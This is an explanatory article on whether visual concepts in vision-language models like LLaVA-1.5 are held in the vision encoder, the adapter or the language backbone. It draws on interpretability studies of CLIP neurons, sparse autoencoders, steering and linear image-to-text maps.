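# Where visual concepts are stored in vision-language models: the vision encoder, the adapter or the language backbone

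## How a vision-language model is built, and what "stored" can mean

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Given a photograph of a horse and the question "What animal is this?", it writes "horse". Many of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A small trained adapter, also called the projector, projection or connector, maps these vectors into the input space of the language backbone. The backbone, a language model first trained on text alone, writes the answer.

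The encoder was trained on images and the backbone on text before the two were joined, so when the combined model writes "horse", it isn't obvious which part supplied the concept. People who want to correct a model that mistakes mules for horses, or to remove its knowledge of a private person's face, need to know which weights to change. The largest part has about 350 times as many weights as the smallest.

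### One photograph, three parts

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because many of the experiments on this question use it. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from CLIP's image encoder, a two-layer adapter and Vicuna, an open chat model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Captions therefore shaped what the image encoder learned to distinguish, even though it doesn't produce text.

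The model first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder passes the patches through 24 layers. In each layer, every patch can draw on every other, so the vector for a patch on the horse's flank may also contain information about the legs or the field behind. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, the settings file of a public copy of the model. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

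The adapter turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the width that Vicuna's input requires. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives both figures. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (Verma, Choi and colleagues, 2024) puts the adapter's size at about 20 million weights. The adapter processes every patch separately, using the same weights each time. It can re-express what one patch vector already contains, but it cannot combine an ear, a mane and a hoof from different patches into a horse, so either the encoder does that beforehand or the backbone does it afterwards.

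The 576 outputs are the visual tokens. The model places them before the word vectors of the question, and the backbone processes the whole sequence in 32 layers with about 7 billion weights. These are more than 95 percent of the model's weights, according to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. In Vicuna, each position can draw only on earlier positions. The states of the visual tokens inside the backbone are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and the model has to assemble its answer at the later text positions.

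What each part could learn depends on how the model was trained. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaVA in two stages and kept the encoder frozen in both, meaning its weights did not change. They first trained the adapter alone on 595,000 images with captions, then trained the adapter and backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with suitable replies. LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages, with 558,000 and 665,000 examples. After the second stage the backbone is no longer a text-only model, so a neuron in it that responds to pictures of horses could have acquired that response from the earlier training on text or from the second stage.

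Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by freezing more of the model. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) introduced a system that keeps the language model frozen and trains only the image side. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter, for nine pairings of three encoders with three language models. Anything such a model learns about horses from its image-caption training has to be stored in the adapter.

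### Inside the language backbone

The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one running vector for each position in its input. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this at each position:

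$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, which moves information from one position to another. Any information about the horse has to pass through attention to get from the visual tokens to the answer. $m$ comes from the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

After the last layer the final vector has to become a word. The model multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each entry in its vocabulary, about 32,000 entries in LLaVA-1.5, and so obtains one score per entry. This step is unembedding. A further function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The score for "horse" is the dot product

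$$s_{\text{horse}} = u_{\text{horse}} \cdot h^{\text{final}}$$

where $u_{\text{horse}}$ is that word's column. Because $h^{\text{final}}$ is the sum of everything the layers wrote, the score is a sum too (again apart from rescaling), and one can work out how much a single layer, or a single neuron, pushed the model towards "horse". Researchers also unembed vectors from the middle of the network, a method known as the logit lens. Nothing guarantees that a middle layer already uses the coordinates of the last one, so an unreadable result there does not prove that the vector lacks meaning.

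The feed-forward block is where most of the discussion about storage takes place. In its classic form it is

$$m = W_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}} \cdot h) = \sum_i \mathrm{GELU}(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. Each $i$ in the sum is one MLP neuron, with $k_i$ a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. If the residual stream points in the direction of $k_i$, the neuron activates and adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the stream. The vector $v_i$ is the same for every input.

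*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating these pairs as a memory. The key $k_i$ is a pattern to recognise, and the value $v_i$ is what to write when that pattern occurs. For example, a neuron for horses would have a key that matches when a horse is the subject and a value that raises the scores of words like "horse" and "mane".

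Their evidence came from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, often just a shared last word in the lower layers and more often a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers. The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues unembedded each value and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the key's strongest passage. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, and in layers 11 to 16 the match rate rose to only 3.5 percent, though that is still far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

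They also found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and that in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. So the weights can store a concept across many neurons, and failing to find one "horse neuron" is weak evidence that a layer doesn't store the concept of a horse.

Vicuna, like most current language models, replaces GELU with a gated function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input to set the weight on each value. The output is still a weighted sum of the values. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied the key-value interpretation to several newer models and compared it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent activations with a few active features. The models'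 own neurons were about as easy to interpret, so the key-value interpretation is still reasonable to use.

### Stored, present, used

"The encoder contains the concept of a horse" can mean several things, which call for different evidence. A part *stores* the concept if its weights hold what is needed to produce or recognise it. The weights don't change with the input, so the part still stores the concept while the model processes a picture of a bridge. The concept is *present* in a part if one can read it from the part's activations, the numbers that the part computes for a particular input. The model *uses* the concept if changing those activations changes the answer. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between facts stored in a model's parameters and information that travels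 from the prompt to the output.

Presence is the weakest of these senses of "stored". The pixels of a photograph already contain enough information to tell a horse from a cow, but we would not say that the image file stores the concept. Researchers therefore ask whether a *simple* method can read out the concept, because a powerful enough one could do the recognising itself.

A model can also encode a concept without using it. Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Encoded but Unused* to distinguish failing to encode the red from encoding it but failing to use it. At each layer, their method unembeds the visual tokens that cover the object and checks how the correct word ranks against the alternatives, here "red" against the other colours. A small classifier then uses these rankings to classify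 whether the evidence was encoded. From tests on more than 6,000 images, with questions about colour, material and shape, they estimated that the models had encoded the evidence but not used it in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

The classifier can pick up a misleading cue or miss evidence that is there, so Veikherman and colleagues also computed cautious lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. These bounds depend on an assumption about how the classifier behaves when the object is made easier or harder to see. In a separate experiment, increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had found evidence as when it had not. Both results indicate that, at least for simple attributes, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacked the information.

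Researchers test for presence and use mainly with probes, ablation and activation patching, none of which locates storage by itself.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict, say, whether the image shows a horse. If it succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but probes can also succeed on a model with random weights. In text experiments by Ye and colleagues, probes reached 87.6 percent on the feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and 83.7 percent on a copy with random weights.

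Ablation means switching off a neuron, a layer or a token to see what disappears from the output. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens on and directly around an object, about 33 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, with an average token. The model then left the object out of 72 percent of the descriptions that had included it.

In activation patching, researchers run a model once normally and once on an input altered to spoil the answer. They then copy activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restore the answer. For example, Basu and colleagues paired a photograph of the Space Needle with a question about the city where "this building" stands. They then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" and looked for the layers whose original activations restored the answer "Seattle".

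### Three candidate answers

Perhaps the encoder holds the concept. CLIP would already group horses together and apart from mules, and the rest of the model would only attach a label. A probe on the encoder's output should then detect horses before any language model is involved, and freezing the encoder while the other parts train should reduce accuracy only a little. With a replacement encoder that gives horses and mules the same vectors, the model should be unable to tell them apart except by guessing from the surroundings, because no later part can restore a distinction missing from its input. Damaging the encoder's horse neurons should impair answers about photographs but not answers to purely written questions about horses.

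Replacing the vision encoder has a large effect on caption quality. Krojer and colleagues tested different encoders with the same three frozen language models. Captions scored an average of 6.8 out of 10 with CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images with text, and 4.4 with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The gap may arise because DINOv2 lacks some of the concepts, or because it has them in an arrangement that is harder for a small adapter to convert.

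The second candidate is the adapter. On this view, the encoder supplies a visual pattern associated with horses, and the adapter has learned from captions to turn it into something close to the backbone's vector for the word "horse". If so, the visual tokens should be readable as words when they enter the backbone. Training only the adapter, with the encoder and backbone frozen, should be enough for the model to name things. An adapter trained for one backbone should fail with another, since each language model has its own vector space. Destroying the adapter wouldn't distinguish between the three candidates, because all visual information passes through it and the model would lose the ability to name pictured things whichever one is right. Partial damage would be more informative if the model could no longer name the horse but a probe could still detect it in the visual tokens.

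Alternatively, the adapter may deliver vectors that do not yet correspond to words, and the backbone may connect them to what it learned from text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) argue for a version of this, in which translation between image and language happens deeper inside a frozen language model. If the backbone makes this connection, freezing it should leave the ability to recognize visual concepts largely intact, because the relevant neurons would have formed during text training. Replacing the backbone with a model trained on very little text about horses should worsen answers about pictured horses, even with the same encoder. Damaging the backbone's horse neurons should worsen answers about both written and pictured horses, whereas damaging the encoder should affect only answers about pictured ones.

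Freezing a part of the model mostly shows when that part acquired what it contributes, since its weights don't change after the parts are joined. It doesn't measure how much the part contributes compared with the others.

The concept of a horse probably has several aspects, so these answers don't necessarily exclude one another. The encoder could store what horses look like, the adapter could store the link between that look and the backbone's vocabulary, and the backbone could store the facts that horses eat hay and that people race them. Questions about the horse's colour and its diet would then depend on different weights. An experiment that finds "the concept" in one part of the model has usually tested only one of these aspects.

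The three-part split fits some models less well than LLaVA. Flamingo, an earlier model from DeepMind, feeds visual information into the language model at several depths through additional cross-attention layers. BLIP-2 has an adapter called a Q-Former, which condenses the image into a small fixed number of vectors and can combine information from different patches in the process. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a modified LLaVA-1.5 that takes features from every fourth layer of the CLIP encoder and injects them into the backbone at several depths. When developers train a single network on images and text from the start, there is no text-only backbone for comparison, so it is hard to isolate what the model learned from text alone.

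## Concept neurons in the vision encoder

The simplest way for a vision encoder to store the concept of a horse is in a single neuron that fires for horses. Some neurons in CLIP come close to this. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons for celebrities, emotions, brands, holidays and parts of the world, which makes it a natural starting point for the view that the encoder stores visual concepts.

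### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues studied several CLIP models but focused on RN50x4, which has an older design than the encoder in LLaVA. Its image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each neuron is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. They concentrated on the last convolutional layer, which has roughly 2,500 neurons, and relied on two tools. The first, feature visualisation, starts from a meaningless image and gradually adjusts its pixels to make a neuron fire more strongly, until the image approximates the neuron's ideal input. The second runs a large collection of images through the network and finds the ones that activate the neuron most.

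Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders, people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the comic-book character and a picture of the printed word "spider". The encoder receives only pixels, so it must have learned to read the word. Goh and colleagues called such neurons multimodal. Papers on language models also use this term, but apply a different test for it. Goh and colleagues compared neuron 244 with a neuron that neuroscientists had described in the human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a face neuron in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones or to text.

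To find out how typical this was, they checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76 percent interpretable, and another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things that each made sense on their own. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from about 64 to 88 percent.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can be a poor guide to what it responds to at weaker activations. Goh and colleagues therefore also labelled images from the whole range of activation for a few neurons, without knowing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. The strongest images were a better guide for a Donald Trump neuron than for an East Africa neuron. At the Trump neuron's highest activations, more than 90 percent of the images were related to him, and weaker activations included his associates, such as Mike Pence. The East Africa neuron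 responded most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium activations, which are far more common, it mostly responded to people's ethnicity.

### From neurons to classes

A neuron for dogs doesn't by itself distinguish a husky from a spaniel. To see how CLIP's neurons combine, Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class $c$ the probe computes a score

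$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight that the probe gives it for that class, and $b_c$ is a constant. Training penalises the weights, so most of them end up at zero. On average only three neurons per class kept a weight, and the right class was still among the probe's top five guesses 56.4 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 0.5 percent.

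The surviving weights are easy to understand. Neurons for birds count towards albatross, magpie and bald eagle, and neurons for string instruments count towards cello and banjo. A probe that adds up three numbers can do very little of the recognition itself, so most of the processing that distinguishes a cello from an albatross must happen before the probe.

This is evidence that the concepts are present in the layer. The best-known evidence that a classifier uses them comes from the finance neuron, number 1330 according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, which fires for piggy banks and also for a row of dollar signs. If the classifier relies on this neuron, dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog should push the answer towards "piggy bank", and they do. In a larger test, Goh and colleagues printed the dollar signs at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 photographs, changing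 about 7 percent of the pixels, and the classifier labelled 36.4 percent of the photographs as piggy banks. With the word "trash", it labelled 95.4 percent as waste containers. They found both texts by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to writing, so they had predicted the mistakes from the neurons.

The dollar signs also change the activity of an unknown number of other neurons, though, so the test does not isolate neuron 1330. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating a single neuron. CLIP's image side has fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, so combinations of neurons represent the rest. For example, "bored" is roughly the neuron for relaxed plus the neuron for grumpy. To check these combinations, Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image, which contained nothing that could have excited the other neurons, and raised the most important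 neuron by hand. The match with the emotion word improved.

### No San Francisco neuron

OpenAI's announcement also contains a counterexample. When the researchers ran their own holiday and other personal photos through CLIP, it could often recognise that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the city didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction or some more complicated shape.

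A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Write the layer's activations as a list of numbers $x$, one per neuron, and take a second list $d$ of the same length. The dot product

$$d \cdot x = \sum_i d_i x_i$$

then measures how far the activations point along $d$. A concept with its own neuron is the special case in which $d$ has a single non-zero entry, and the sparse probe's classes have about three. For San Francisco the entries might be small and spread over hundreds of neurons, some of which respond a little to steep streets and others to fog or bay windows. Each of these would also fire for plenty of other cities, and someone inspecting them one at a time would see nothing special, but the sum could still be high for San Francisco and low for Seattle.

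Working this way lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with 2,500 neurons has room for only 2,500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Any one image contains only a few concepts, so the small overlaps between their directions rarely do much harm. The idea that networks do this is called superposition. The drawback is that one neuron helps represent several concepts. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

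Most people whom CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. Anyone who wants to remove a private person's face from the encoder is therefore unlikely to find a single neuron to delete, and deleting the neurons that contribute would damage other concepts too.

### Taking CLIP's output apart

Unlike directions elsewhere, directions in CLIP's output can be labeled with text, because CLIP's text encoder places sentences in the same space as images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this shared space to find out what the parts of the image encoder contribute. It studies transformer versions of CLIP, the type that LLaVA uses.

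Besides the image patches, these encoders process one extra position, the class token. A matrix $P$ turns its final state into the vector that CLIP compares with captions. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, this vector is a sum (again leaving out rescaling):

$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{\ell} P a^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell} P m^{\ell}$$

Here $z^0$ is the class token's starting state, and $a^\ell$ and $m^\ell$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs, as in the language backbone. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head sums contributions from all the patches, so the attention terms split into one vector for every combination of layer, head and patch. All these vectors are in the space that CLIP shares between images and text.

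To see which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over many images. In a CLIP model the same size as LLaVA's encoder, replacing the terms of every feed-forward block reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Replacing the attention terms also had little effect on accuracy, except in the last four layers.

They then labelled the 64 heads in those four layers using TextSpan, which starts from a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from the output and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. When the only variation left was along the directions of 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was still 72.77 percent.

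Some heads specialised. One head's descriptions were of shapes, including a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Another's were of numbers, and a third's were of places, such as Rio de Janeiro and the Arizona desert. A head for places could let CLIP recognise San Francisco without a neuron for it, because the head's output can point in a different direction for each city. Many other heads had no clear theme.

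Gandelsman and colleagues used their labels to make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds image set, water birds and land birds appear against water or land, and CLIP tends to classify them by the background. When the researchers averaged the contributions of the heads they had labelled as concerned with location, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Part of this gain had little to do with the labels, because averaging ten random heads raised accuracy to 57.7 percent in the best of five tries. With the largest encoder they tested, the gain from the labelled heads was only about six points.

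LLaVA takes the patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, so it never uses the class token's final state or anything the last layer computes, including the counting head's output. The decomposition shows what CLIP's weights can separate in CLIP's own output, but LLaVA may receive the same information in another form.

It would also be wrong to conclude from the averaging test that the feed-forward neurons are unimportant. A neuron can affect the output by way of later attention heads that pick up what it wrote. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculated this contribution, which they call the second-order effect. For a neuron $n$ it is

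$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{\ell', h, i} \left(p_i\, \alpha_i^{\ell',h}\right)\left(P\, W^{\ell',h}\, w_n\right)$$

The sum runs over the patches $i$ and the heads $h$ of all later layers $\ell'$. In the first bracket, $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at a patch and $\alpha$ is the class token's attention to that patch. In the second, $w_n$ is the neuron's fixed output vector and $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to it. The first bracket depends on the image, but the second contains only weights, so this is one of the few results here that directly concern where concepts are stored.

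A neuron could push the output in a different direction through each head, but one direction per neuron was a good approximation. Each neuron mattered for less than 2 percent of images. But the directions rarely corresponded to single concepts. For example, one neuron's labels included a stretch limousine, a motorhome and a yacht.

To test this, they looked for words that neurons happened to link with the wrong class and had an image generator include those things in pictures. Of 100 such pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For pictures of horses meant to be mistaken for cars, the figures were 5.3 and 1.0. These accidental links can mislead CLIP, but they usually don't decide its answer.

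The study also shows why switching neurons off can understate their importance. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small CLIP with averages and let the later layers run as usual, accuracy was 52.3 percent. When they removed only the second-order effects of the same neurons, it was 29.6 percent. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for missing ones. Many neurons also encode the same concept, so an encoder can lose one of its horse neurons with little visible effect.

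### Changing features inside the encoder

If concepts are directions across many neurons, one can try to find the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It takes an activation vector $z$, turns it into a much longer list $f$ with only a few non-zero entries, and rebuilds the vector from those:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

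TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and each feature has a fixed direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training makes $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs $z$ best when its features match things that recur in images, such as pencils.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are, as measured by DINOv2. In a 1,000-question survey, people's judgements of which set of images was more focused on one thing agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. The best features scored close to the maximum of 1, while the best of the encoder's original units scored 0.01.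 Those units are single coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect them to be meaningful than the ResNet neurons that Goh and colleagues examined in 2021, so the low score doesn't contradict the earlier study.

They then inserted an autoencoder with about 65,000 features between LLaVA's encoder and its adapter. To add a concept, they set one feature to a high value at every patch, rebuilt the patch vectors and let the rest of LLaVA run unchanged. They gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They could also suppress a concept. As they lowered a feature for knives below zero, LLaVA at first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still mentioned the strawberries.

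These are selected examples, but Pach and colleagues also tested 1,000 features on the white image and asked for a one-word description each time. They used CLIP to measure how well each word matched the images that most activate the feature. The average rose from 0.212 without the change to 0.259 with it. Correct pairs of photographs and class names score 0.283, so the change closed about two thirds of the gap.

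This is much better evidence of use than the dollar signs, since it changes one direction in the encoder's output and nothing in the picture. LLaVA's training left the encoder frozen, and Pach and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the encoder alone, so whatever separates pencils from other things was there before the encoder was connected to a language model. The settings are artificial, however. No photograph would produce a feature at full strength in all 576 patches, and pushing a feature below zero goes further than switching it off. The autoencoder also loses information. In tests on CLIP's last layer, a version that allowed 20 active features reproduced only 66.8 percent of the variance, and some concepts may be in the missing third.

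In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, whose encoder was trained with captions and then frozen, and InternVL3, whose encoder continued to learn together with the language model. They showed each model a white image, added a feature's direction halfway through the encoder, and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element. To check the description, they used an image generator to draw pictures from it. If the description was right, the feature should respond more strongly to these pictures than to random photographs.

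For 1,000 features in Gemma 3, it did so in 69.1 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. With random directions of the same length, the figure was 43.9 percent. So the language model's descriptions depended on the particular direction, not just on the encoder being disturbed.

The method also helps separate a feature's concept from things that often appear alongside it in the images that activate it most. Given the top images for one feature, the model described a bird on a branch among blossoms. When Ferrando and colleagues added the feature to a white image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. The birds were probably in the top images because birds sit on branches. Overall, though, descriptions from top images did slightly better, at 74.0 percent, and combining the two methods did best, at 80.6 percent.

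Two of their results suggest that the language backbone contributes a good deal to these descriptions. With the encoder's features held fixed, the descriptions improved as the backbone grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion weights. When they gave the largest model a white image with no feature added, it described a bird in flight, while the smaller ones correctly reported that the image was blank. A description can therefore contain things the encoder never supplied. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that autoencoders applied to the encoder alone do not reveal how the language model interprets the features.

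If changing a feature in the encoder makes the model answer "pencil", this shows that the encoder separates pencils from other things and that the answer depends on this separation. It doesn't show whether the encoder's pencil direction is already linked to something like the word, or whether the adapter or the backbone makes that link.

### What the categories owe to captions

Even where the encoder's weights do separate a concept, the concept may not be purely visual. A spider, a man in a red and blue suit and the printed word "spider" look almost nothing alike, but they share the language around them, which reached CLIP through its training captions. Goh and colleagues call this "inverse grounding", in which vision takes on abstract categories from language instead of language acquiring meaning from vision. Some of CLIP's associations look very much like habits of online writing. OpenAI's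 announcement mentions a neuron for the Middle East that is associated with terrorism, and one for immigration that responds to Latin America.

Other categories seem to need no captions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) reports features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments in DINOv2, which was trained without text. The members of each group look alike, unlike spiders and Spider-Man. Horses look alike too, so an encoder could probably learn to group them without text, though it might not connect them with the printed word "horse".

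## What an image encoder and a text-only language model share before they are joined

An encoder trained only on images may group horses together, but a language model trained only on text may not be able to use that grouping. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested whether it could by connecting frozen image encoders to a frozen language model through a single linear map, the simplest kind of adapter. Only the map was trained, so any concept in the captions had to come from the encoder, the language model or the map.

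### Captions through one linear map

The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and learned from text. For each vector $e_i$ from the encoder, the map computes a visual token

$$p_i = W e_i$$

with the 4,096 numbers that GPT-J expects at each input position. Merullo and colleagues trained $W$ on about 3 million images with captions, adjusting it so that GPT-J gave the correct captions a higher probability. They call the method LiMBeR. When the encoder is BEIT, $W$ has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-J's number.

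The experiment used three encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without labels or text. NF-ResNet50 learned to classify photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its training included category labels but no sentences. CLIP learned from full captions. The controls were copies of BEIT and NF-ResNet50 with random weights, and a version of BEIT further trained to classify images.

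The caption score in the table, CIDEr, is higher when a caption shares words, especially informative ones, with people's captions of the same image. For the animal test, Merullo and colleagues had GPT-J caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. The last column gives GPT-J's results on answering questions about an image after four worked examples.

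| Encoder | What shaped it | Visual tokens | Caption score | Right animal | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 144 | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | images, then class labels | 196 | 51.0 | not given | not given |
| NF-ResNet50 | class labels | 2 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | images alone | 196 | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | nothing | 2 | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
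| No image | | 0 | | | 37.0% |

BEIT's captions were much worse than CLIP's but far better than those from an untrained encoder. A language model can therefore get usable information from an encoder trained without language data.

Tuning the encoder and adding small trainable layers to the language model brought little benefit. Merullo and colleagues also trained a version of MAGMA, an earlier system that does both, with the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J. Compared with the fully frozen version, it scored lower on captions (47.5 against 54.9) and only slightly higher on questions, at 41.5 percent.

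### Similar animals, wrong names

When GPT-J named the wrong animal, its answer was usually plausible. Merullo and colleagues measured how close the wrong answers were to the correct ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The wrong answers averaged about 0.8 for all three trained encoders, on a scale where 1 means the same concept. From this and similar results, they concluded that all three encoders transfer visual properties about equally well, but that those trained with language are better at fine categories. For example, given a photograph of a squirrel, BEIT might supply "small, furry, lives in woodland", which GPT-J could turn into "rabbit".

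The figure of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems. All 50 animals are mammals, so they are close together in WordNet, and an animal picked at random from the list scores 0.76. The untrained encoder scored 0.64.

A second measure separates the encoders better. The image collection lists 85 properties for the animals, such as stripes, claws and living in the jungle. Merullo and colleagues checked how well the properties of the animals that GPT-J named matched those of the animal in the picture. A score of 1 means that all the properties of the real animal ranked above all those it lacks. Random animals scored 0.71, the untrained encoder 0.74, BEIT 0.89, NF-ResNet50 0.96 and CLIP 0.98. BEIT therefore transfers properties, though by this measure not quite as well as NF-ResNet50 and CLIP. The scores also count correct names, which favours those two encoders. When each animal was compared only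 with the one it was most often mistaken for, the two shared 62 percent of their properties when BEIT was the encoder, 68 percent when it was NF-ResNet50 and 59 percent when it was CLIP.

The averages also hide large differences between animals. With BEIT, GPT-J named the horse in 85 percent of horse photographs, compared with 94 percent with NF-ResNet50 and 92 percent with CLIP. The BEIT figure was only 16 percent for giraffes and zero for raccoons. An encoder trained without any text can apparently distinguish horses fairly well, although these figures don't show how often GPT-J also called other animals horses. The scoring accounts for part of the low average. Polar bears, Siamese cats and four other animals with two-word names scored zero with every encoder, probably because the scoring program checked captions one word at a time.

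On questions about images, GPT-J did worse overall with BEIT's visual tokens than with no image. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEIT's vectors don't correspond well to the categories that words stand for. The breakdown by question type supports this only in part, because BEIT's tokens did help GPT-J with some questions about content. For questions that begin "what animal is", accuracy was 10.2 percent without an image, 16.8 with BEIT, 28.6 with NF-ResNet50 and 63.6 with CLIP. For "what sport is", accuracy was 22 percent without an image and about 37 percent with either BEIT or NF-ResNet50.

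Most of BEIT's shortfall came from other kinds of question, on which CLIP often did badly too. On "how many" questions, GPT-J was right 33.6 percent of the time without an image, 23.3 percent with CLIP and 18.8 percent with BEIT. On questions that begin "is this", GPT-J also did worse with either encoder than without an image. These encoders add 144 or 196 visual tokens per picture to GPT-J's input, compared with two for NF-ResNet50, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for this difference. A long run of unfamiliar vectors may make a frozen language model worse at following the worked examples. If so, the 31.7 percent understates how much BEIT can contribute.

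### Could the map have learned the categories?

The map $W$ was trained on 3 million captions, many of which mention animals, so one could argue that $W$ stores the categories and that the encoders only supply features of varying quality.

A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the numbers in a vector, but it can't apply a rule such as "striped, and shaped like a horse, but not a tiger" unless the encoder has already arranged its vectors so that a weighted sum separates the cases. With untrained encoders, maps trained the same way led to captions that named the right animal 0.4 percent of the time, which confirms that training on captions is not enough by itself.

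The fine-tuned BEIT is a better control because it has the same design as the original BEIT and saw images from the same collection, with only the class labels added. With the same kind of map and the same training captions, the caption score rose from 22.3 for the original to 51.0 for the fine-tuned version, so the difference must come from the encoder's weights. On NoCaps, a second set of images that includes many less common objects, the fine-tuned BEIT scored 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9.

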